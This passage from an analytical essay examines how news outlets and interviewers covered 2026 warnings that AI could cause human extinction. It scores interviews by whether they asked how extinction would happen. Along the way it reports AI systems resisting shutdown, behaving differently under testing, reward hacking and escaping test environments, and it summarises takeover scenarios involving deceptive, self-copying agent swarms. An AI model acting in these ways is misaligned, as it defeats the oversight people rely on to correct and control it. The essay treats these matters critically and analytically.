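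Williamson, Leong, Briefly News and The Next Web's first article left the remark out. Hubinger made it in a separate post, so a journalist working from a screenshot of his first reply would not have seen it. But without it, readers may think Hubinger was talking about the chatbot on their phones, and they don't learn that the danger he described depends on AI first improving itself into something far more capable.

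The wording mattered outside the news. Sky News reported that Darren Jones, a former chief secretary to Keir Starmer, cited Hubinger's comments in a letter asking the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, to seek a multinational treaty on AI.

### What the articles mainly set out to answer

Scrutiny involves more than accurate quotation, so the table sorts fifteen articles from the days after the posts by the question that takes up most of each one. The articles are a hand-picked sample in English, mostly from American and British outlets, so the proportions can't be reliably generalized to the press as a whole. The sample includes *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a Fortune article about the reaction.

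| Main question | Articles | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Who said it, and what did they say? | Fox Business; The Next Web; Axios on the three researchers; Leong; Williamson; Briefly News; Open Magazine; Huamani; Gaydio | 9 |
| Why did it spread? | Lichtenberg; Gizmodo | 2 |
| Is the motive sincere? | Axios on Coxon's shares | 1 |
| What should be done? | Forlini | 1 |
| How would it happen? | Axios on how AI could kill us all; Axios on the extinction debate | 2 |
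| How did Hubinger reach the number? | none | 0 |

Some of these choices are debatable, since the Axios article on the extinction debate is partly about why the warning alarmed people, and Open Magazine spends several paragraphs on what Coxon fears. Different sorting could move an article or two between rows, but the last row would stay empty. The Next Web and Axios both said that nobody can measure such a probability, but neither reported what Hubinger had based his on. The small technology site tbreak, which is outside the sample, came close by noting that Anthropic had not published a technical forecast with the same probability.

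A news report written within hours has to establish who said what, so it is understandable that nine articles fall in the top row. Fox Business also asked Coxon, Hubinger and both companies for further comment, and Huamani contacted Coxon but received no reply.

But they could have reported more without an interview. Marks's post was public, and it came closer to an argument than the other two statements because it explained why developers can't reliably control their systems. That explanation addresses the third step of the usual reasoning, failed alignment, but none of the fifteen articles includes it. Axios quoted only Marks's opening point, about what developers believe and how worried the senior ones are, and Lichtenberg wrote that Marks had echoed Coxon's account.

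The two articles about the spread of the posts examine why they reached so many people. Lichtenberg compares Coxon's audience with the 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024, and suggests that public anger about data centres had made people more receptive. He also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's theory of the availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. A cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one. Lichtenberg concludes that Coxon's huge audience does not make his claim more credible than earlier ones, a useful caution in a week when news outlets were reporting the view count.

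### What reporters asked Coxon

Coxon spoke to several journalists. Gizmodo reports that he gave The Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted, so the newspaper had more time than most outlets to question him. Its reporter Amrith Ramkumar later discussed the story in PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026).

According to Gizmodo, Wired asked Coxon why his warning had drawn attention when so many similar ones had not. "I think it's basically a question of timing", he replied, citing recent cases of AI agents escaping from their test environments. In Time, he responded to the label "doomer" by pointing to what the heads of AI companies say in public. The exchanges Gizmodo quotes are about the reaction to Coxon and his place in the debate, but it quotes only a little of each interview, and both magazines may also have asked how AI would kill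 people.

Wired reported that Coxon spoke admiringly of *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, which Gizmodo describes as speculative fiction. *AI 2027* tells a detailed story of how AI development could end in disaster. To get a scenario from Coxon, a reporter could have asked which steps in that story he considers likely and which he would change.

The New York Times played a similar role in an earlier episode. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, he told the newspaper, according to Lichtenberg, that he no longer thought general AI was decades away. That remark explains a change in when he expected general AI to arrive, but not how people would die.

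Axios's article is mainly about the shares Coxon gave up by leaving early, but it also includes some evidence relevant to the argument. He told Axios that models "know when they're being tested". If so, good behavior in a test is weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners later. This makes the warning more precise and makes The Peak's version, in which control is already gone, harder to defend.

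### Axios on how it could happen

Axios gives the most direct answer to the missing question in an explainer in which its reporters ask, "So how would AI kill us all, exactly?" They describe two broad paths. In the first, people use very powerful AI as a weapon, for instance to make biological or chemical agents. In the second, people lose control of the AI. A rogue system might evade oversight, copy itself and resist being shut down. It could then help to develop such weapons, cripple infrastructure with a cyberattack, or centralise power in a way that brings down civilisation. Axios adds recursive self-improvement as another feared pathway.

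This is more than most of the coverage offered. Axios also acknowledges that there is "no scientific way" to determine the odds and quotes Hinton, whose own range is 10–20%, as saying that anyone who gives such figures is "just making a wild guess". The highest figure it lists is 99.99%, from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy.

The paths stop short of extinction, though. A cyberattack on power and water supplies could kill enormous numbers of people, but to cause extinction it would have to kill everyone, including people who never depended on those supplies. The fall of civilisation would also leave survivors, and Axios doesn't explain how AI could kill them too.

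It is also unclear whose scenario this is. Axios attributes the two paths to experts in general, while Hubinger had named superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement. His 10% estimate may not include a terrorist using AI to design a virus, but readers who see it next to both paths could reasonably assume that it covers both.

The second explainer, on the extinction debate, describes much the same dangers under three headings: people with new powers to do harm, machines that act on their own, and AI that improves AI faster than anyone can follow. Axios also suggests that inside an AI company, a 10% p(doom) can be "shorthand for enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology", whereas outsiders hear a safety alarm. To illustrate the outsiders' reaction, Axios imagines Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a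 one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison preserves Hubinger's distinction between present and future systems, which many ordinary reports lost. But Axios doesn't report whether Hubinger meant his estimate as shorthand.

### Fortune's call for specifics

Forlini makes the sharpest complaint in the sample about vagueness. He writes that Coxon's post is "vague, with no proof" and has no specific examples that the public and regulators can easily act on. Coxon doesn't name a project that someone could shut down, publish emails or screenshots, propose legislation or say which leaders should resign. Forlini cites similar objections from two other journalists. Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said that Coxon was not revealing any non-public information about the companies' practices.

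Much of this is fair. Coxon accused two companies of acting irresponsibly, and a reporter should want evidence for that factual charge. Internal documents could also be evidence about the risk itself. Forlini mentions one example Coxon might have described, a moment when leaders realised the technology was slipping beyond their control. Such an episode would support the fourth step of the usual argument.

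Most of the specifics on the list, however, concern misconduct and remedies. Documents that prove negligence would not show whether the technology can kill everyone, since a company can be careless with a harmless product or careful with a deadly one. Assessing the extinction claim requires details about what the AI would do and why nobody could stop it, which Forlini doesn't ask for.

According to the headline, the "most essential question" is "What are we supposed to do about it?" Forlini says a friend who reports on the arts asked much the same thing in a group chat. Coxon had given a partial answer by appealing to his fellow researchers and raising the possibility of a temporary ban on improving AI models. According to Open Magazine, he also thought recent incidents might make it more realistic for the leading American companies to coordinate their pace. He did not say how a ban would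 work or who would enforce it.

But Forlini's friend would need to know how AI is supposed to kill everyone before judging any answer about what to do, because the remedy depends on the scenario. If the main danger is that terrorists will use AI to make a pathogen, controls on biological tools might help, and Axios mentions a RAND report with nine strategies against AI-assisted bioweapons. Such controls would do much less about an AI that improves itself beyond human control. Limits on automated AI research would be a more obvious response to that danger.

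## Do interviewers ask how AI would kill everyone?

In an interview, the person who predicts extinction is there to explain it, and a full transcript shows what the interviewer asked as well as what the guest said. One can therefore read a transcript question by question and check for four things:

1. Does the interviewer ask how AI would kill everyone?
2. Does the interviewer follow up on a weak link, meaning a step that the guest has left unexplained or that there is some reason to doubt?
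3. If the guest gives a probability or a date, does the interviewer ask where it comes from?
4. Does the interviewer ask what would change the guest's mind?

An interviewer can press a guest hard about politics, money or motives without ever asking how AI would kill everyone.

### Eight questions on CNN

John Berman interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on CNN's morning programme on 19 September 2025, the week their book came out. The rush transcript from CNN (2025) contains eight questions, here in paraphrase:

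1. Why are you so convinced that everyone will die?
2. How close are we to that moment?
3. What do you say to people who point out that nuclear weapons didn't wipe us out in the 1950s?
4. What warning signs do you see?
5. What can we do about it?
6. How much would a treaty ban?
7. Do people want to shut AI down while the stock market is booming?
8. Would you oppose a military strike on a dangerous data centre in another country?

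The first question comes closest to asking how it would happen. Yudkowsky answered in one sentence that if people go up against something much smarter and faster than they are, with better technology and no particular feelings about them, the result will be "a short death" and not a fight. This explains why people would lose to such a system, but not why it would kill them. Most people have no particular feelings about beetles and don't set out to exterminate them. The book's answer is that the AI would use up the Earth's resources for some goal of its own, but CNN's viewers didn't hear it. Berman could have got that answer by asking, "If it doesn't care about us, why would it kill us?", but he asked about timing instead.

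His third question came closest to a challenge. Soares replied that nuclear weapons were as destructive as people feared, and that humanity survived because people worked hard to prevent a war. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the old alarm was baseless. It also invites the question of what a superintelligence would do, since nobody has seen one, whereas by the 1950s everyone knew what a nuclear bomb does to a city.

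Berman's question about warning signs drew out the most evidence. Soares said that AIs had resisted being shut down, changed their behavior when they noticed a test, and cheated on problems. He said these "may be warnings" and that nobody really knows what is going on inside the systems. His answer did not explain how a program that cheats on a problem becomes one that can kill people. Berman next asked what anyone could do about the threat.

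The rest of the interview was about remedies and politics, the subject of half the interviewer's questions. Yudkowsky called for an international treaty to stop AI from becoming any more capable, and said that if diplomacy failed, bombing a data centre would be better than the destruction of the human species. A viewer could come away without knowing how AI would kill anyone.

The only figure in the conversation was "two to three years", which Yudkowsky attributed to the AI companies and did not endorse. Berman assumed near-certainty with the words "so convinced" and didn't ask how sure they were or what could make them less sure.

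Judging by the time stamps, the interview lasted about five minutes, in a half-hour that also covered Jimmy Kimmel's suspension, a lawsuit against Ticketmaster and a manhunt. Berman asked eight questions, which left less than 40 seconds for each question and its answer. But Yudkowsky's explanation of why everyone would die took perhaps 13 seconds, so Berman could have fitted in one follow-up by leaving out the question about the stock market.

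### Asking a reporter instead

After Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, some broadcasters questioned journalists about his claims. On PBS News Hour, Geoff Bennett talked for seven minutes with Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal, who had interviewed Coxon the day before.

Bennett did ask how AI would kill everyone, though his question supplied part of the answer. He suggested that people who give such warnings mean a "theoretical chain of events" involving a far more capable system, not a chatbot that is out to kill everybody. Ramkumar then described a chain in which models train themselves, become much more powerful, learn to reject human commands, gain control of drone swarms or robots, and "might decide that humans aren't necessary to fulfill their objectives".

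In well under a minute, Ramkumar touched on every step of the usual reasoning. The two people Berman interviewed had written a book on the subject but did not cover every step. Like Yudkowsky's answer, Ramkumar's last step doesn't explain why a machine that doesn't need people would kill them. Bennett turned to the motives of people who warn about the danger.

A follow-up would have been of limited use, because Ramkumar was only relaying a view. He spoke of what "people say" and of "one or two of the scenarios", so it isn't clear which scenario was Coxon's. Bennett could have asked what Coxon had said when Ramkumar asked him how AI would kill everyone, but instead he asked what more Coxon had said about his decision to leave.

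Bennett also wrongly attributed the "roughly 10 percent chance" to Coxon, and Ramkumar didn't correct him. The estimate was Evan Hubinger's. Ramkumar had just quoted Hubinger as saying "we think", but Hubinger wrote "I personally think". Neither Bennett nor Ramkumar mentioned how Hubinger had arrived at the figure.

In NPR's *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns* (2026), host Sacha Pfeiffer likewise questions a reporter, Huo Jingnan. A reporter can explain jargon and bring in critics. Ramkumar, for example, mentioned the view of David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, that Anthropic uses talk of doom to hype its models and raise money. But a reporter can't say what evidence would change Coxon's mind.

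### Coxon with Anderson Cooper and Megyn Kelly

Anderson Cooper interviewed Coxon himself on CNN on 9 September. Coxon gave viewers some kind of scenario, describing autonomous agents breaching critical infrastructure and mass-producing biological weapons, according to i24NEWS's *A senior AI researcher who resigned warns*.

i24NEWS's direct quotations are mostly about speed. Coxon said that current models aren't intelligent enough to outsmart people to the point of extinction, but that recursive self-improvement could well begin within a year or two. That would start the phase in which, as Hubinger had argued, there is a chance that everyone could die. "That is coming soon", Coxon added. The headline turned this into a quotation that "the scenario in which we all die" is coming soon, leaving out the word "chance".

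TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) reports one of Cooper's questions, whether the companies' calls for policy were merely "lip service", and Coxon's answer that they were "begging to be regulated". Grabien's video excerpt, *Fmr. Anthropic Researcher*, seems to show the same answer at greater length, with Coxon saying that the people running the companies would love an international body to slow everyone down.

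This was a sensible question for a man who had just left one of those companies. But it concerns what the executives believe, and Coxon could be right that they are sincere even if they are wrong about AI. The published accounts don't establish whether Cooper asked for the scenario or Coxon volunteered it, or whether Cooper asked how a biological weapon would reach every person, so they aren't enough to score the interview.

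The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote the next day that, as far as he knew, Coxon had not made his argument explicit (*No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, 2026). Marcus considers Coxon a good witness to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, but says that other parts of the warning are speculative or outside Coxon's expertise, and that the media too rarely distinguish between the two. An interviewer can do so by asking whether a guest saw something or inferred it.

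Marcus also gives a good version of the missing question. He asks how a machine being superintelligent and wanting to take over would lead to the death of the entire human species, and says he has never seen anyone from Coxon's side give a sophisticated answer.

Megyn Kelly had more time with Coxon on 10 September, in what her website describes as his first long-form interview since his post. The page, *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path*, lists two main topics: the danger itself, including the ways AI could wipe out humanity, and Coxon's alleged political motives, including a supposed connection to Bernie Sanders' legislation against AI. The interview therefore covered how AI could kill everyone, but the list doesn't show whether Kelly accepted Coxon's first answer.

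Coxon also talked to CBS News, whose *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow* (2026) quotes him as saying that the development of AI "doesn't look that different from say, 'Terminator'". In that film, machines fight a war against people, whereas he reportedly described biological weapons to Cooper. Someone who had heard both interviews could have asked him which scenario he considered more likely.

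### Ross Douthat's pressure test

Ross Douthat, a columnist at The New York Times, was better placed than Berman because his podcast gave him far more time and he had read his guest's scenario beforehand. The guest was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of *AI 2027*. The edited transcript, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), runs to 24 pages.

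Douthat took Kokotajlo through the scenario stage by stage. When Kokotajlo said that AIs might secretly pursue goals other than those their makers intended, Douthat asked where those goals would come from. Neither Berman nor Bennett asked this, although the misalignment step depends on the answer.

Kokotajlo explained that an AI's goals come from its training, not from a line of code. Similarly, a call-centre worker may seem to want only to solve your problem but care more about whatever determines their pay. In *AI 2027*, the company grades its AIs on how impressive their research is and adds some honesty training. It can't look inside them, so it can judge their honesty only by whether it catches them lying. The AIs end up caring more about succeeding and appearing to behave well than about obeying.

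Douthat also objected that even if a superintelligence can design a factory for robot plumbers, someone still has to find the land and the supply chains, which are in human hands. He would bet on five to ten years before there were many such factories. Kokotajlo called this reasonable but expected things to go much faster, because governments afraid of losing to China would set up special economic zones with no red tape. "That's your bet?" Douthat asked. "That's what we guess", Kokotajlo answered.

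He then moved to what he called "a little bit of pressure testing", asking whether AI's tendency to make things up might limit how far it could go, and whether an AI would need to be conscious to develop a view of its own destiny that left no room for people. He also doubted that intelligence makes every goal achievable. He pointed out that an AI slightly better than an advertising agency at selling Coca-Cola can't control a democracy.

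Kokotajlo completely agreed with the last point. He said one has to consider each ability separately and ask how much real power it would bring. He cited the Second World War, when the United States took a couple of years to turn car factories into bomber factories. He estimated that superintelligences could turn car factories into robot factories in perhaps six months. Listeners can check this reasoning by asking whether building robots is much like building bombers.

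Most of Douthat's objections were about speed, and Kokotajlo had one good reply to all of them. Taking five years to transform the economy instead of one would help little if the AIs deceived the government and the companies the whole time. Kokotajlo's argument therefore depends on the deception, which Douthat questioned less closely. Douthat asked why people can't tell which AIs are only pretending to cooperate, and Kokotajlo said that the AIs behave differently when they think someone is testing them. But in *AI 2027*, researchers find signs of deception, and the company then chooses an easy fix that merely covers up the problem. Douthat didn't ask why a company with that evidence would do this.

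Douthat and Kokotajlo discussed the killing only briefly. Douthat described AIs that expand into space and have no more use for human beings, and asked what happens. "And then they kill all the people, all the humans", Kokotajlo said. Douthat compared this to exterminating a colony of rabbits that makes it harder to grow carrots. Kokotajlo agreed and said that anyone who wanted to see what it looks like could read *AI 2027*. After a joke about *The Matrix*, they moved on to the scenario's happier ending. In 24 pages, neither of them said how the AIs would kill everyone, and Douthat, the interviewer, was the one who suggested a motive.

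Near the beginning, Kokotajlo said that his best guess had moved from 2027 to about 2028. Douthat joked about the "extra year of human civilization", but he missed the chance to ask why the date had moved. He would have learned something about Kokotajlo's method and the kind of evidence that changes his mind.

By the four questions at the start of this section, the three interviews compare as follows:

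| Interview | How would it happen? | Follow-up on a weak link | Where does the number come from? | What would change your mind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berman with Yudkowsky and Soares | partly: asks why they are convinced | partly: raises nuclear weapons | no | no |
| Bennett with Ramkumar | yes, but asks a reporter | no | no | no |
| Douthat with Kokotajlo | yes, at most stages | yes, several times | no | no |

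The third column is a little unfair to Berman and Douthat, because their guests didn't offer a probability of extinction. The results in the fourth are harder to excuse, because that question takes five seconds to ask and suits any guest. Kokotajlo came close to answering it unprompted when he said he would be watching how companies fix reward hacking, in which an AI learns to score well without doing what its makers wanted, and whether the fixes solve the underlying problem or only hide it. Douthat didn't follow up on this and asked about regulation next.

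### Christiano in 300 words and in 99 minutes

Coverage of Paul Christiano in November 2026 lets us compare formats with the same speaker in the same month. Gibbs (2026) reported on the first of his Toronto lectures in a Newsweek article of fewer than 300 words, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*. She quoted his remark that recent developments in the field were much like the signs one would expect "shortly before something really bad would happen". She also mentioned that he had discussed the risk of a takeover and an incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. But she didn't report which other signs he had in mind, or how they might lead to a takeover.

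The headline addressed the reader as "you", but Christiano had spoken about most people in the room. Gibbs was covering a lecture, not interviewing him, and her article carried a note that the story was still developing. She included a statement Christiano made in September, when he joined the OpenAI board. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk "to an acceptable level". A reporter interviewing him could have asked what level he would accept.

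Five days later, Dwarkesh Patel published a 99-minute interview with Christiano. Patel began by asking for his assessment of the situation. When Christiano spoke of a severe risk within 6 to 12 months, Patel checked that he meant a risk of AIs taking over or disempowering humanity, and only then asked how high it was. Christiano's answer was therefore tied to a specific outcome and time window, which most of the September coverage had left out or mixed up.

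Christiano's reply, "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", is less precise than it sounds. It covers any risk above 5.5% if one measures closeness by subtraction, or above about 3.2% if one measures it by ratio, as people often do with small probabilities. Constantin's headline gave the figure as "about 10%", which is the natural reading but more precise than what Christiano said.

Two of Christiano's other figures set some limits: a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, and a takeover risk of well over 10% at full speed. If those two conditions are roughly the same and a takeover within the year would require superintelligence, then the full-speed risk is between 10% and 33%, and the chance of a takeover once superintelligence exists is more than 0.10 ÷ 0.33, or about 30%. According to Patel's introduction, Christiano also thinks that no single current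 approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. These figures are consistent, and an interviewer could ask him whether he multiplied estimates like these to reach the takeover figure or judged it directly.

Patel's list of chapters gives nine minutes to why an AI might want to take over and almost fifteen to how it could do so. The chapter on how is nearly three times as long as Berman's whole interview. Häggström (2026), a mathematician who writes about AI risk, summarised the resulting scenario in *Timelines are getting crazy short*. In it, a rogue swarm of AI agents inside a company gains control of it and copies itself out. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure that depends on the internet and overthrow the American government.

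Unlike a warning about "something really bad", this scenario is specific enough for a critic to question at several points, such as how the swarm finds enough computers to run billions of copies. The scenario ends with a takeover because that is what Christiano was predicting, and none of the chapter titles mentions extinction. A journalist who cites the interview as an explanation of how everyone dies would still need to ask him how a takeover would lead to that.

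It is unclear whether Patel tested the scenario or mainly gave Christiano room to present it. Some of the chapter titles contain objections, such as why revenue growth is slowing if AI progress has doubled. Another title concerns the gap between simulation and reality, which matters if a system trained inside a data centre has to act in the outside world. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows AI closely, wrote approvingly in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) that the episode, "more than usual", gave Christiano an opportunity to explain his perspective and deliver an urgent message.

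The host also shares much of the guest's outlook. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says he expects superintelligence by 2030, though he has also argued for a year and a half that today's models lack basic learning abilities. An interviewer who shares a guest's outlook can more easily understand an answer well enough to ask the next question, but he may not notice an assumption they both make.

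Christiano's past forecasts suggest another way to ask the fourth question. In an earlier conversation with Patel, he put the chance of very powerful AI arriving at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. A one-in-three chance within a single year is a huge change from those forecasts, so evidence clearly does change his mind. An interviewer could ask which evidence changed it and what he would have to see to change it back.

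His picture of the danger seems to have changed too. The 2026 scenario, in which a swarm seizes its own company, is much more sudden than the one he gave Daniel Filan in 2021 on AXRP, a podcast about research on existential risk from AI. In that interview, Christiano described people handing over work to something like 100 billion AI "employees", until the system was much more powerful than humans and nobody could reverse the change. Filan contrasted this with the view that one day "all humans will wake up dead", which made it easier for Christiano to say which ending he expected.

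### Does more time produce better questions?

Some interviewers do press hard in long interviews. Patel spent four hours with Yudkowsky in 2023, trying to come up with reasons why AI might not kill everyone, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. They debated Patel's main reasons for thinking doom unlikely for 69 minutes. Patel thought Yudkowsky had explained why Patel was wrong, though Yudkowsky's critics needn't agree.

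Other hosts have organised interviews around the steps of the argument. In October 2025 the writer Robert Wright talked to Liron Shapira of the campaign group Pause AI. According to the chapter list from NonZero Newsletter (2025), they spent about seven minutes each on Yudkowsky's vision of the apocalypse and the question "Does intelligence want power?", and twelve on his comparison between training an AI and biological evolution. The question about power concerns instrumental convergence, the part of the argument that David Thorstad found weakest.

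In the same month Soares, who had answered CNN's questions in minutes, was a guest on a podcast about ideas. The programme notes for *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (Greenberg, 2025) also include the evolution comparison, along with the question of whether AI really differs from earlier dangers such as nuclear weapons and pandemics. Yascha Mounk also spoke at length with Soares about what happens when machines develop motivations, and at what point people could no longer contain them. In 2026 Patel spent 28 minutes of his interview with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt on "a concrete scenario". So the complaint that nobody asks how AI would kill everyone is false of podcasts, whether or not the answers are good.

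Ezra Klein's interview with Yudkowsky for The New York Times drew mixed reviews even from people who take the risk seriously. One admirer thought Klein was sceptical but sympathetic, and covered all the important points without getting stuck on any. Another thought many of Yudkowsky's answers assumed too much for newcomers to follow in a format much shorter than the book. Neither review shows how Klein would do on the four questions, because an interviewer can cover every point without pressing on any.

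The questions depend on why a guest is there and what the guest knows, as well as on the time available. Berman's guests had come to discuss a book that calls for a halt to AI development, so the halt was an obvious subject. Coxon was in the news because he had resigned, so interviewers wanted to know why he left, whether his former bosses were sincere and whether he had a political motive. He had spent three years building language models and could speak with authority about how fast they improve, but that gave him no special knowledge of epidemics or power grids.

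A guest may also have no more detail to give. Kokotajlo told Patel that in an earlier scenario he had tried to work forward step by step from the present. When he got to 2027 and AI began to automate its own development, he "chickened out", deleted the last chapter because there was so much uncertainty, and published the rest. A patient interviewer may get no further than that point, but "I don't know what happens after that" would still be a useful answer for the audience.

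But length explains only part of the difference. In a seven-minute segment, Bennett got a rough but complete chain of events with one question. Douthat had time to discuss rabbits, robot plumbers and *Star Trek*, but he let the final step pass in a sentence. It helped Douthat most that he had read the scenario and had specific doubts about it, and a television presenter with five minutes could prepare one such doubt.

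An interviewer can also let a second expert ask the questions. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, who expects slower progress. Patel had expected a debate, but the two agreed more than that, which made it easier to see exactly where they differed. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They also disagreed about how well such AIs would treat people, and about how much it matters that today's models mostly seem nice.

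The two ended with predictions for 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, expects AIs that can beat any video game on Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

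## Is it fair to demand a step-by-step scenario?

Some people who predict extinction accept that they should be able to explain how it would happen. When Spencer Greenberg asked Nate Soares for the basic argument in October 2025, Soares listed five questions newcomers might start with, including "how would they kill us?", according to Greenberg's transcript. But his co-author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, has argued that nobody can predict exactly what a smarter opponent will do. If he is right, a speaker could have good reason to expect disaster without being able to describe it, and an interviewer who insisted on the details would be asking for something nobody could provide.

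### Why critics want to see the steps

People can check an argument step by step only if they know what the steps are. If someone says that AI will kill everyone by shutting down power grids, an engineer can at least estimate how long the power would stay off, which isn't possible if the claim is only that AI will kill everyone. A professor of AI made this complaint about the 2023 extinction statement, whose signatories had, in the professor's view, offered no tangible scenario.

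Gary Marcus asks how a superintelligence bent on takeover would kill every human. His question is harder to dismiss because he grants that superintelligence will presumably arrive eventually and lets readers assume that nobody could simply unplug it. Human conquerors with overwhelming force have usually left survivors. An AI might have less use for the people it defeated, but that claim needs its own support.

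Some people in AI safety raise this objection too. According to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, AI safety advocates widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to dominate the world, but whether this would lead to extinction is "more controversial". The reviewer also argues that the details matter in practice, because slightly different stories of a takeover call for different research and policies. Monitoring computer chips, as the book proposes, makes most sense if the danger comes from a few enormous data centres, and would help much less against a system that had already copied itself onto millions of ordinary computers.

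A scenario also lets people from other fields join the discussion. Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, writes that most AI insiders who predict doom know very little about the areas where they expect the extinction event to originate. Marcus says much the same about their knowledge of war. An epidemiologist or a military historian could correct a bad scenario, but they would have little to check if told only that a superintelligence would find a way to cause extinction.

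### Losing to a stronger chess player

The usual reply to the critics is a chess analogy. A beginner playing a grandmaster can't predict which moves will beat them, because that would take a grandmaster's skill, but they can be very confident that they will lose. The publisher's description of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (2025) applies this to AI and says that superintelligences would crush humanity "as easily as modern algorithms crush the world's best humans at chess".

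The point about chess is correct, and one can even put a number on it. Chess players have Elo ratings, which go up when they win and down when they lose. If the stronger player's rating is D points higher, the weaker player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

Magnus Carlsen, the best human chess player of his generation, has had a rating of about 2,850. Estimates for the chess program Stockfish 14 are around 3,550. From that 700-point gap, we can calculate that Carlsen's expected score is about 0.017 per game, or less than one point in 50 games, without predicting any moves. The comparison is rough, because programs mostly earn their ratings against other programs.

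Someone can predict who will win a chess game without predicting the moves, but that prediction relies on ratings drawn from the results of many earlier games. Nobody has such ratings for humanity and a superintelligence, because the two have never competed. A person who predicts extinction therefore needs another basis for their confidence, and an interviewer can reasonably ask what it is.

Chess also has fixed rules, so a player can't invent a new piece or switch off the opponent. In the real world, both sides have more options, and Yudkowsky stresses the ones people wouldn't see coming. He imagines sending the design of an air conditioner back to the 11th century. Craftsmen might build it and still be astonished by the cold air, because they wouldn't know how a gas's pressure affects its temperature. A superintelligence might likewise use some fact of nature that nobody has discovered.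 This is a good reason not to assume that a list of known dangers is complete. But a speaker who relies on unknown methods has less reason to be sure that those methods exist, or that people would find no defence.

Chess players start with equal forces, but a grandmaster who starts without a queen can lose to a decent club player. In a conflict with AI, people would start with the factories, weapons and power stations. They could lose that advantage if they gradually handed over their work to AI, as in the future Paul Christiano described in 2021. How much they had handed over before a conflict started could matter as much as the difference in intelligence.

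Intelligence also helps more in some games than in others. In noughts and crosses, a careful child can draw against a supercomputer, because perfect play by both sides always ends in a draw. Taking over the world is more complicated, but nobody knows how much of the result would depend on thinking and how much on materials, time and luck. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares skip this question by defining intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world. By that definition, anything intelligent enough can shape the world, so the definition assumes their conclusion. This is a fair criticism of the definition, but it does less damage to the argument as a whole, because AI companies now build agents that carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

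Finally, a chess opponent is trying to beat you, whereas the earlier steps of the extinction argument have to show that an AI would oppose people at all. The loser of a chess game also usually still has pieces on the board, and checkmate means that the king can't escape, which is closer to a loss of control than to extinction. So even if the rest of the analogy holds, it doesn't answer Marcus's question.

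### Why a detailed story can seem too likely

Another reason to be careful about demanding a scenario is that people judge detailed stories badly. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called one such mistake the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 they asked professional forecasters about the following year. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates. This can't be right, because every future in which both things happen is also one in which relations are suspended. Adding the invasion made the story less probable, but it felt more convincing because the invasion supplied a reason for the break.

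In general, for any two events A and B:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of AI causing human extinction this century is 5%. Now add some details:

- If three in ten of those extinctions involve an engineered disease, the chance of extinction with such a disease is 1.5%.
- If in one fifth of these cases the AI waits until its factories no longer need people, the chance falls to 0.3%.
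- If one tenth of the remaining cases happen in 2030, it falls to 0.03%.

The last version is the most vivid, but it is less than a hundredth as likely as the general claim. A critic who proved it impossible would lower the overall risk from 5% to about 4.97%. A vivid scenario may therefore convince people more than it should, and a critic who disproves one may wrongly think they have also refuted the general claim.

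But the 5% is the combined probability of all the ways AI could cause extinction, including ways nobody has thought of. If the speaker can't describe even one way with a reasonable chance of working, or if the same obstacle blocks every way they describe, the estimate should come down. Speakers may reserve part of their estimate for unknown methods, but they should say how large that part is, because a 5% risk that comes almost entirely from unknown methods rests on very different evidence from one that comes mostly from disease.

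Critics can also make the opposite mistake of dividing a story into so many uncertain steps that almost anything would seem improbable. A passage in *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, part of a debate between bloggers, mentions both mistakes and concludes that "errors are possible in both directions".

Much of the dispute goes away if the questioner asks for a mechanism rather than a step-by-step scenario. A chess coach can't list the moves a grandmaster will use to beat a beginner, but can explain that the grandmaster looks further ahead and recognises more positions. Soares gave Greenberg a mechanism of this kind for misalignment. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar and fat that kept their ancestors healthy. Once people could make any food they liked, the same taste led them to Oreos. Soares similarly expects training to leave AIs with drives that look harmless while the AIs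 are weak but lead to different results once they have more options.

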